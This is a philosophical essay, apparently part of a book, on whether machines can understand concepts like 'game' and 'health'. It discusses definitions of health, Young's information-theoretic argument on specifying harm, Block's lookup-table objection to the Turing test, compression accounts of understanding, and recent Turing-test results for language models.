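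Hurka answers the misfits by arguing that climbing shares the important features of golf and chess, so we should classify it with them. This may be a good reason to adopt Suits's concept, but it isn't evidence that people already had it. Wittgenstein allowed for such proposals in §76, where he says a sharply bounded concept of a game would be related to his own but not the same. He was also writing about the German word *Spiel*, which covers much that English speakers would call play.

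*Game Definition* (Stenros, 2022) surveys definitions proposed since the 1930s and finds that scholars seem to agree only that rules are somehow central. Even that is doubtful if catch is a game without rules. But these scholars plainly knew what games were before they defined them, so understanding the concept can't depend on having the correct definition.

### Three accounts of health

Health might seem easier to define, because biology and medicine study it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines it by comparing a person's organs and bodily processes with those of other people of the same sex and age group. Nordenfelt (2007) sets out Boorse's definition in *Understanding the Concept of Health*. The normal function of a part is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. Health is the absence of disease, and a disease is either an internal state that reduces some functional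 ability below typical efficiency or a limit on that ability caused by the environment.

Boorse regards all this as a matter of biological fact. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse cannot defend that claim. Much depends on the comparison group. Being unable to conceive is typical for a woman of sixty but not for a woman of thirty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, Boorse also accepts that only convention settles how far below average a function must fall before it counts as diseased.

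Nordenfelt defines health in terms of the whole person. Somebody is completely healthy, on his account, if her body and mind enable her, in standard circumstances, to reach all her vital goals, which are whatever she needs for minimal happiness in the long run. He supports this with the story of John, who has had stomach pains and has missed a week of work. John knows that he is ill before any doctor has looked for a disease. He is fully healthy again only when he can go back to work, even if the disease has already gone. Nordenfelt gives ability priority over feeling because a patient in a coma feels nothing but is in very poor health.

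The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) defines health much more broadly. Under its definition, a person who has no disease or infirmity is healthy only if she also enjoys "complete physical, mental and social well-being". Nordenfelt calls this utopian because almost nobody reaches that state. The definition also conflates health with happiness, although people can be healthy but miserable about money, or dying but happy among their family.

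Applied to the same people, the three definitions give different verdicts:

| Case | Boorse | Nordenfelt | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, well controlled with insulin | Not healthy, because the pancreas makes too little insulin | Healthy, if she can reach her vital goals | Not healthy, because she has a disease |
| Infertility in a woman of thirty who wants no children | Not healthy, because she falls below the norm for her age and sex | Healthy, if her long-run happiness doesn't require children | Unclear, since the definition doesn't explain what counts as an infirmity |
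| A fertile woman taking contraceptive pills | Not healthy, if applied strictly | Healthy | Healthy, if her well-being is otherwise complete |
| A runner with an undetected tumour | Not healthy | Depends on whether the tumour will keep her from her goals | Not healthy |
| Grief after a death | Healthy | Healthy, if she can still reach her goals | Not healthy |

The philosopher Rachel Cooper raised cases like the first and third against Boorse. She argued that patients whose drugs control a chronic condition function normally but still have a disease, and suggested that disease is a disposition to malfunction. Boorse may not need this change to account for diabetes, because his definition applies to parts of the body, and the pancreas still functions below normal however well the injections work. Nordenfelt's verdict depends on what "standard circumstances" include. If they include a steady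 supply of insulin, a patient might stop being healthy when the supply fails, before her body has changed.

Boorse and Nordenfelt disagree most clearly about infertility. Boorse can soften the disagreement by saying that the woman has a disease but is not ill, because he defines illness as a disease that makes a person's life worse. In *Wakefield's harm-based critique* (2024), he still rejects Jerome Wakefield's view that a condition must harm the person who has it to count as a disorder.

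The runner is a harder case for Nordenfelt than it looks, because most people would readily say that someone with a tumour is not healthy. In a later chapter of *Health, Illness and Disease*, he observes that our intuitions vary on whether a person with a disease can be healthy, and that we seem to mean slightly different things by "health" in different contexts.

### How people without a theory use the word

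In several experiments, researchers have looked for a definition in ordinary usage. Many experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of a person. The researchers change one detail, such as how common the person's condition is, and see whether participants' verdicts change.

*Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* reports two experiments of this kind, covering bodily and mental conditions. In one, whether participants judged a condition a disease depended on both how common it was and how good or bad it was. The effect of frequency disappeared when the researchers controlled for normality. This counts against Boorse's account as a description of ordinary thinking, because he gives statistics a direct role, though he treats pathologists as the authorities on the word "disease".

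*What is mental health and disorder?* (Varga, 2024) found that people treated mental health as more than the absence of disorder, and that their values influenced who they counted as mentally healthy. Their judgments about disorder depended more on whether they thought something in the person was failing to work properly. But that depended partly on how the person described felt about the condition and how things turned out for them, so the finding supports a biological account of disorder less than it first appears to.

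*Mapping lay concepts of health* drew a conceptual map for each participant, showing how close the word "unhealthy" lay to three groups of concepts concerning disease, lifestyle and the ability to function. The word lay closest to lifestyle, then to disease, and ability played only a minor part. Participants differed widely, and a person's map predicted how they would later apply the word to vignettes.

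The word "unhealthy" may have skewed this result, because people also use it to describe food and habits. Even so, none of the three definitions mentions lifestyle, and the idea Nordenfelt favours came last. The differences between participants matter more for the bit-string argument. If people who all understand the word weigh these factors differently, their understanding can't consist in sharing one definition.

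Some patterns in people's verdicts are not part of the concept, though. *They Had It Coming!* describes evidence that a person's apparent moral character can influence whether others judge them healthy or diseased. Most people would probably call that a mistake if someone pointed it out. A machine that copied human verdicts perfectly would copy this mistake too, so matching the majority is not the same as understanding health.

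### A dilemma for the bit-string argument

If understanding a concept did mean possessing its definition, a computer could easily store and print what it needed. Suits's short definition of playing a game has 55 characters, including spaces, and takes up 440 bits. A defender of the bit-string argument will answer that a dictionary also contains definitions and understands nothing. That is true, but it shows that having the words is not enough. The natural further requirement is the ability to apply them, such as working out which obstacles are unnecessary and why a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole.

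If understanding is instead an ability to judge cases and extend the concept to new ones, as Wittgenstein's examples suggest, then a string can't itself be understanding, but it can give a machine an ability, as a chess program does when a computer runs it. Nothing in the argument rules out a program that gives a computer the ability to understand "health" or "game", and only tests can show whether an existing program does.

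The defender can reply that understanding is a conscious grasp of what health or a game is, rather than a definition or an ability. This reply has some merit, because a student who finally sees why running for a bus differs from racing the timetable has an experience, and a machine might give all the right answers without having one.

However, a person can understand a concept without being conscious of it at the time. A doctor still understands health when she is asleep or thinking about her tax return. If a conscious grasp is necessary for understanding, she need only be able to have it from time to time. It isn't sufficient either. A man may feel certain that he has grasped what games are, yet wrongly insist that the card game patience can't be one because it has no opponent.

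A defender of the bit-string argument can still say that understanding requires consciousness as well as ability, and nobody has refuted that view. But the objection then fails if computers can be conscious, and the rest of the argument is unnecessary. If computers can't be conscious, that alone rules out a conscious grasp of health, whatever form their outputs take. It also rules out toothache, which is not a string either and involves no abstract concept.

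### Young on harm and finite specifications

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that no finite specification can capture such concepts. Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge concerned with AI safety, asks whether anyone can tell a machine exactly what harm is so that it can avoid causing any. Harm is close enough to health for the answer to matter here, although Young does not argue that machines can't understand.

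Young first considers simpler ways to specify harm. A list of harmful states fails because chemotherapy may harm one patient and help another. A system that predicts harm needs an independent standard to check its predictions against. A book of rules goes out of date when people recognise new kinds of harm, such as emotional harm.

The main argument uses Shannon's information theory. Let O be the correct classification of every state as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the classification is without the specification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

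In the proof, Young says that O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would determine O completely. From this contradiction, Young concludes that no specification is perfect.

The weak point is the word "external", because the theorem is false if the word only means that the facts don't depend on the specification. For example, half of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 are even, so their classification as odd or even has an entropy of one bit. Whether a number is even doesn't depend on any program, but the rule "even if the last binary digit is 0" classifies every number correctly. That removes the whole bit of uncertainty, so I(O;I) = H(O). The theorem also fails if nothing is harmful, because H(O) is then zero and mutual information can't be negative.

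If "external" instead means that the facts contain information missing from the specification, the theorem is true by definition. It then doesn't show that harm is external in this sense, which Young needed to prove.

A second argument concerns ambiguity. Young defines the semantic entropy of a concept as H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m), where P(m) is the probability that people mean m by the word. If "harm" were equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Young conjectures that when this figure is above zero, no formal system can guarantee agreement with the truth about harm. But "bank" also has more than one meaning, and a dictionary lists them. A program could list the meanings of "harm" in the same way and ask the speaker which one they mean.

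Young suggests measuring the gap by having people label 1,000 cases of medical triage, in which staff decide whom to treat first. In the paper's example, H(O) is 0.8 bits, reflecting strong disagreement, and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. Such a result would show that this system was imperfect, but not that every system must be. The measure also fails to separate disagreement between people from variation between cases. If everyone agreed on which cases were harmful, and those made up exactly half the total, the entropy would be a full bit despite the agreement.

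Young's discussion of triage is more persuasive than the theorem. A hospital may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and treating five with moderate injuries. Treating the one limits the worst harm to any individual, while treating the five may limit the total harm. Perhaps nothing in the concept of harm settles which is better. If so, a specification that leaves the matter open is not missing a fact. Likewise, if nobody has settled whether catch is a game, a description of the concept "game" should leave that unsettled.

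Young considers the objection that doctors make life-and-death decisions without complete definitions of health or harm. Young's answer is that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every field, and don't start out with human values. These are good reasons to be cautious about what we let machines do, but they don't show that a machine needs a complete definition of a concept to understand it. Young agrees that medicine manages with imperfect definitions.

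Any rule book for health or harm written in advance will probably still miss some cases. In §80, Wittgenstein imagines a chair that vanishes, reappears and vanishes again. People have no rule for whether to call it a chair, but nobody concludes that they don't understand the word. People also learn these concepts from a limited number of examples, so if finite training can't produce understanding of an open-ended concept, people don't understand such concepts either. The gaps in a rule book are therefore no reason to think that a program couldn't learn from examples how to apply a concept to new cases.

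### A checklist for competence

Wittgenstein's remarks on explaining what a game is, and the disputes about health, suggest five things that someone who understands these concepts can do. What the person says in doing them needs to be consistent. For example, someone who says that a woman with well-controlled diabetes is not healthy because her pancreas makes too little insulin should say the same about a man who takes tablets for an underactive thyroid, or explain the difference.

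In disputed cases, an examiner should test whether the person can see what the verdict depends on, rather than require a particular verdict. An examiner who accepted only one verdict on infertility would have to fail either Boorse or Nordenfelt, both of whom understand health very well. Low sexual desire is another disputed case. In *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, Varga, Latham and Stegenga asked both whether it is a disease and whether doctors should treat it, and a competent person can answer those questions separately.

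| Ability | Game | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new cases | Tells racing the timetable for fun from running for a bus | Tells a fast pulse after a sprint from the same pulse at rest |
| Giving reasons | Explains why carrying the ball to the hole doesn't win at golf | Explains a verdict on diabetes and applies the same reason to thyroid disease |
| Handling disputed cases | Shows what can be said for and against counting catch or diving | Shows why infertility matters to one account of health and not to another |
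| Inventing examples | Makes up a game that people can actually play, with rules that don't make the goal impossible | Describes a patient whose infection has gone but who is still too weak to work |
| Noticing where the concept does not apply | Sees that the "game" a hunter shoots is something else | Sees that a stone is neither healthy nor ill, and that a "healthy profit" is not a medical matter |

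## Competence as the measure, and the lookup-table objection

An examiner could test a machine on every item on this checklist through a keyboard and mark the answers without knowing what produced them. Some philosophers hold that a machine that always did well would understand health and games, or at least that there would be no further question about it worth asking. The philosopher Ned Block replied by describing a machine that would always do well by looking up every answer in a stored list.

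### From Turing's test to practical mastery

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a test based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator playing against a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

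Turing treated passing his test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which he said that passing the test was not the same as thinking but was near enough for his purposes.

Turing also compared his test to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's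 day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. The machine gives reasons and notices where a phrase applies, as the checklist requires.

Others have made stronger claims. Philipp Koralus, in *Reason and Inquiry* (2022), held that competence is what is worth caring about in understanding, for people and for AI. On this view, understanding may involve more than competence, but the rest doesn't matter. Robert Brandom, in *Reason in Philosophy* (2009), equated understanding with competence. He advised mathematics students to practise until they had mastered the inferences rather than wait for an "inner light". Queloz and Beckmann, in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), quote both philosophers and think that both lose a distinction worth keeping.

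Daniel Dennett argued that competence can exist without comprehension. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what addition is. Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of simpler competences, so he was not a sceptic about machine understanding. But if he is right, competence alone does not show whether a machine is more like a termite or more like an architect, who understands what she is building.

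### Block's machine

Block set out his objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first tried to improve on Turing's test, because human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like manner or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

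Block therefore left out the judge. On the view he wanted to test, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, whatever they are. He spoke of a capacity so as to include people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness. He then described a machine that has this capacity:

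1. Programmers consider every series of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, there are finitely many.
2. They keep each series that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. They store all these conversations in the machine.
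4. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
5. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

In a smaller version, the programmers store only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point, so the conversations form a branching tree.

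According to Block, the lookup-table machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it there. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Similarly, if the machine gives an excellent answer on whether catch is a game, it shows that the programmers understand games, because the machine has only matched one series of letters with another.

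This example is harder to answer than Searle's Chinese room because Block specifies exactly what his machine does, and the process is very simple. Searle didn't specify the contents of his rule book, so his critics could suppose that following the rules was complicated enough to amount to understanding.

Block thinks a computer could be intelligent even though people built it, so he rejects the obvious complaint that his reasoning would rule out all computers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is not its parents'. He also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different mental processes, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out the table because its processing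 is so simple, and it would be no more intelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, without programmers. Block admits that he can't say what kind of "richness" the processing would need.

### How large the table would be

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, different strings of 100 words. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store one string, a lookup table of all the strings would need about 10³²⁰ universes.

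Nearly all these strings are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish still leaves too many. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, or about five per word, there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) plausible strings of 100 words. Block assumed that an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, and arrived at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

McDermott, a computer scientist, estimated how many different remarks the interrogator could make in a single turn. He allowed up to 85 words, most of them from a list of 10,000, with some invented words and punctuation, and got about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any known particle, so the universe could not hold even the replies to the opening remark. A table for 50 exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

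In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation the largest possible lookup table could support. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so a table of N bits can support about log₂ N bits of conversation. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, people talk at about 17 bits per second.

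| Store | Conversation it covers |
|---|---|
| One bit in every cubic Planck length of the universe | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for signals to cross in time | 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter limit on storage from quantum gravity | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Waiting for a bigger universe is no use either. In one ten times as old, the 37 seconds would increase by less than one.

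By the same formula, a table stored in the 10⁹ bits that Turing expected his computer to have would cover only about six words of conversation. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, enough for a table covering about eight words. Any such model that converses sensibly for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Lin (2026) likewise points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that training gives these models an approximation to the probabilities of what comes next, not a table of ready-made completions. They do memorise some passages word for word, though. A system can also be much more than a table without understanding what it discusses.

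### Whether it matters that the table could not exist

Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case. If a definition of life counted paper clips as alive, we could reject it without having a better definition. He added that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole table could fit into something the size of a head. Even if physics rules that out, he said, such a table would not break any laws of psychology.

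The lookup-table objection is a good reply to anyone who defines understanding as a capacity to behave in certain ways, but a much weaker one to someone who treats behaviour as evidence of understanding. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing along these lines. In their view, he never defined thinking and claimed only that in the actual world whatever passes his test thinks. Shieber also concludes that the objection fails, because the longest test a table could pass is too short to count as a Turing test. A table that nobody could physically build is no reason to distrust behaviour as evidence in actual cases, although it does show that understanding is more than behaving as if one understands.

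Brandom could say that the table has not mastered any inferences, because it stores only their results. But mastery would then depend partly on how a system reaches its replies, which is what Block wanted to establish.

At a conference in 1978, Dennett similarly suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, and he doubted that it would exclude every mindless machine. He imagined a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so the work doesn't grow exponentially, but Block thought that it would be calculating paths rather than thinking. He admitted that his argument for this was incomplete. The example is also less convincing than the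 lookup table, because a simulation of your whole brain would have a counterpart of everything in you that affects your answers, so its processing couldn't be dismissed as too simple.

McDermott objects to the lookup table by asking where it would come from. If a team thought up all the replies, the interrogator would in effect be talking to the team with a long delay, and the entry would be cheating. Suppose instead that someone had an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha. The model can pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so another program could work out all its possible conversations in advance and store them. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimised version of the model that would have whatever mental states the model had.

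When programmers speed up software by storing results, the stored results replace the process that produced them. A child can memorise that 7 × 8 is 56 without being able to multiply, even though somebody once did the multiplication. Similarly, McDermott's table would keep all of the model's replies but might lose whatever made the model more intelligent than a toaster. McDermott does show that Block shouldn't base his argument on the programmers' cleverness, since there might not be any programmers, but this doesn't refute Block's other reason, that the processing is too simple.

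The table's behaviour differs from a person's in one way. Its programmers have to know how long the test will last, and the machine cannot respond after its last entry. Block pointed out that people can't go on for ever either, because they die. A critic may answer that a person given more time and memory would carry on as before, whereas the table would stop. Block accepted this, but noted that stating the difference requires describing mechanisms inside the person, which only a strict behaviourist would object to.

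### Why people ask whether someone understands

Queloz and Beckmann account for what the table lacks by asking why people have a concept of understanding at all. People depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and need to know which of them have what Queloz and Beckmann call robust competence, meaning competence that holds up in unfamiliar cases and changed conditions. Robust competence is hard to observe directly, because we mostly see a small sample of other people's work, done in routine conditions. Two students may have the same perfect marks even though one has memorised the answers.

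According to the "Proxy Hypothesis", the concept of understanding developed as an efficient way of tracking robust competence, which helps people decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from. Asking someone to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if things were different, is quicker than testing their competence directly.

On this account, understanding is a sign of robust competence and one of its sources, but not the same thing, because competence is a matter of what people do and understanding is a matter of how their minds are organised. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had grasped the shape of their orbits, but Achilles was formidable in battle mostly because of his strength and reflexes.

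Queloz and Beckmann define understanding a domain as having a mental model that captures how its parts are related and helps predict and compress data about it. A new driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating, so she can work out what to repair in a car she has never seen. This definition treats understanding as a lasting state that explains an ability, as the case of Chomsky's patient, who lost and regained his language, also suggested.

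### The length of the model and the length of the data

To say how good a model is, Queloz and Beckmann use a measure from information theory. Let D be a set of data and M a model of it. L stands for length in bits. L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of whatever still has to be written down about the data for someone who already has the model. M compresses D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

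where L(D) is the length of the data without any model.

The second term measures how badly the model predicts. Each outcome adds −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gave it. An outcome given a probability of 1 adds zero bits, one given a probability of one half adds one bit, and less probable outcomes add more.

Addition is a simple example. There are 3,249 pairs of whole numbers below 57, and each sum takes seven bits, so a lookup table of the answers takes 22,743 bits. Suppose a program that adds column by column takes 1,000 bits. The table and the program both give every answer correctly, so L(D|M) is zero for both.

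| Sums to reproduce | L(M) + L(D\|M) for a lookup table | L(M) + L(D\|M) for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs below 57 | 22,743 + 0 | 1,000 + 0 |
| All pairs below 1,000 | 11,000,000 + 0 | 1,000 + 0 |

The lookup table is exactly as long as the data, so it compresses nothing and grows with every new sum, while the rule for addition stays the same. The rule also gives the correct answer to 68 + 57 the first time, but a table for numbers below 57 has no entry for it.

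A model doesn't have to be perfect to compress data. Suppose doctors have judged 1,000 people healthy or not, with about half in each group, so that a plain list of verdicts takes 1,000 bits. If a 200-bit rule gets 95 percent of the verdicts right, correcting its 50 errors takes about 286 more bits, for a total of 486, less than half the length of the list. So even if no finite set of rules captures health completely, a system can have a model of it, and a better model will need fewer corrections.

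The formula also distinguishes Block's machine from a system with a model. His table has a reply to everything, so it predicts perfectly and L(D|M) is zero. But L(M) is larger than any set of conversations that could ever take place. On Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the machine has competence without understanding. Part of the richness that Block could not describe is that a richer system reuses the same parts in many different cases.

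Learners need a short L(D|M) for data they haven't seen yet. But they can learn only from past data, and a model that fits that data too closely will pick up accidental patterns. Queloz and Beckmann therefore have the learner minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where a larger λ puts more weight on simplicity. They illustrate the gains with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe catalogued the positions of planets. Kepler's three laws reduced each planet's path to a few numbers, and Newton's laws covered moons, comets and tides as well.

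People have social reasons to favour short models, because they have to show others what they understand and teach it. A machine trained only to predict lacks those reasons. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, meaning that it predicts well using a model too complicated for anyone to read.

A model's length depends on the language we write it in. Plus is shorter than quus in ordinary programming languages, but someone could invent a language in which quus was the basic operation, so the measure won't answer Kripke's sceptic. The choice of language matters less for large sets of data, because translating between languages adds only a fixed number of bits. No reasonable choice would make Block's table short.

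### Signs of understanding

Since nobody can see a mental model directly, Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of one. A person who understands can explain the principles concisely, predict new data, solve unfamiliar hard cases, and say what would happen if conditions were different. The fifth sign is that her mistakes form a pattern. For example, someone who thinks patience isn't a game because it has no opponent will say the same of crosswords. Someone whose answer about patience changes from one day to the next probably has no settled idea of a game.

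Block's machine would show all five signs in conversation, down to Aunt Bertha's characteristic mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the signs are fallible, but say they work because it is difficult, at least for people, to show them consistently without having a model. That reason may not apply to machines, which can store far more than people can. Shieber's calculations show that no machine in this universe could store all the answers, but one could still combine a large memory with shallow rules, so examiners have to test for this with new and altered cases.

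### Objections to the compression account

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a program for making zip files detects the structure of a text rather than of its subject. They are replying to the worry that, if understanding enables compression, such a program understands what it compresses. The program shortens a file by finding repeated strings and common symbols. A stenographer could likewise make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, without being able to predict where Venus will be next week. We therefore have to ask whether a language model is a model of the sequence of words, the grammar of English, or the things that people write about.

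A second worry is that the shortest system isn't always the most enlightening. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" from the single connective "not both". This shortens the list of basic terms, but "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and longer statements soon become unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann answer that L(M) has gone down but L(D|M) has gone up, so the change doesn't help with everyday reasoning. The discovery is still a real advance for someone studying logic.

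Other critics point to understanding that nobody can put into words. A chess grandmaster may see that a position is bad without being able to say why, and Aristotle thought that practical wisdom can't be reduced to rules. But Queloz and Beckmann allow models to be tacit. The grandmaster hasn't stored every position she has ever seen, and her judgement extends to new ones, which suggests that she has a model.

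A pocket calculator is a harder case for Queloz and Beckmann. Its circuits contain a short method that gives every sum it can display, so it compresses the data far better than a table does, yet few people would say that it understands addition. They could answer that a calculator is not a cognitive system, but then we would need to know what makes something one. A better answer is that the domain of addition includes more than sums. A person who understands addition knows that subtraction undoes it and that it gives the same result as counting two groups together, and can tell when a problem about apples calls for it. The calculator has no model of any of this. So a short rule is not enough for understanding a concept, because the model must also cover the concept's connections with others.

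### What competence matters for

A hospital that is considering a program to sort emergency patients needs to know how often it makes mistakes, with which patients, and whether it would cope with a new disease. Proof that the program had no conscious grasp of health would change none of those facts. Likewise, a program that can break into a bank's computers is a threat to the bank whether or not it understands what money is. This is the best case for Koralus's view that competence is what we should care about.

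The objection to Koralus is that the hospital can observe only past competence but must rely on future competence. Two programs with the same record may differ on the first patient with an unfamiliar illness if one has a model of how symptoms arise and the other has picked up accidental features of its training cases. The hospital therefore has a practical reason to care how a program produced its record. Koralus could accept this, because Queloz and Beckmann also hold that people first came to care about understanding for the sake of robust competence.

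Competence settles much less about whether a machine has experiences or can be wronged. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this problem by adopting the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing saw no reason not to extend it to a machine that did well enough in an oral examination. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

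Someone who thinks that competence is evidence of experience can build on this. We judge whether other people and animals have feelings largely by what they do. Kanai and Ma's argument from organisation would also support this view, but only if the machine's abilities came from an organisation like the brain's.

But our evidence about other people goes beyond their behaviour, since they have brains and bodies like ours and share our ancestry. A language model's statements about its feelings are also weak evidence, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about theirs and would probably produce similar statements whether or not it felt anything. Lin warns against treating fluency as evidence of beliefs, desires or moral standing, and recommends describing what these systems can do separately from any claim that they are agents.

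Competence with concepts isn't necessary for moral standing either. A newborn can't do anything on the checklist for health or games, but it can feel pain, and that is enough to make hurting it wrong. A machine might pass every item and feel nothing. To find out whether it felt anything, we would need a theory of which physical or computational processes produce experience, and researchers have not agreed on one.

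## How AI systems do when tested on concepts

Some people who argue against machine understanding predict that computers will fail at certain tasks, which can be tested. Others make no such prediction. Searle assumes that the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers, and Ross grants that a machine might beat every human at chess. Test results therefore neither refute nor support their arguments.

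### An argument that predicts failure

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping prediction. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence, even at the level of a crow:

1. A machine as intelligent as a person would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
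2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) uses conversation as its main example. Landgrebe and Smith say they go "one step further" than Searle, because they deny that a computer could even behave as people do in conversation. They give three reasons. First, conversation lacks the Markov property, which a process has if its next state depends only on its present one. People can suddenly return to a remark from half an hour ago, and Landgrebe and Smith say no known type of model fits such a process. Second, conversations vary so much that nobody could collect enough of them, with the right outputs attached, to train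 a machine. Third, much of what people mean never appears in their words. For example, "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" means one thing between British tourists in France and another between truck drivers crossing from Texas to Louisiana.

The design of current language models avoids many of these problems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that a transformer, the type of network these models use, processes all the preceding text at once, so a remark from the start of a conversation can directly affect the next word. Nobody has to label the right outputs by hand either, because the next word in any document serves as the right answer. The Markov objection applies if the state is only the latest sentence, but a model can take everything said so far as its state. The point about unspoken meaning is harder to answer, since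 text leaves out much of what speakers rely on. But a stranger who overheard the remark about Abbeville would also need another clue or have to ask.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the person in 73 percent of its conversations when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama 3.1 in 56 percent with the same instructions. They chose GPT-4o, without a persona, in 21 percent, slightly less often than Weizenbaum's ELIZA at 23 percent.

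These results don't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who had already said that the test as Turing described it is not a useful criterion. They were writing about conversation on any subject, in which the human makes no special effort to accommodate the machine. But they also made more specific predictions in their book, including that conversation machines would answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question and keep missing puns. By 2024, according to Keller and Eisenmann, Strachan and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony and other non-literal speech, though some of the test material may have been in its training data.

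In their book's second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument and extended it to language models such as ChatGPT.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2024) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody knows how to model complex systems with current mathematics. They claim an impossibility like that of the halting problem but offer no proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They appeal to physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that such mathematics would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus. Rapaport replies that people who lived before calculus couldn't have imagined it either.

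Rapaport also argues that a machine wouldn't need a perfect model. People act on incomplete knowledge, misunderstand puns and sometimes respond badly in emergencies. A self-driving car needs to be at least as safe as a human driver, and that doesn't require a mathematical proof that it will never crash. He adds that every model has to leave things out, because an agent that attended to everything could never act.

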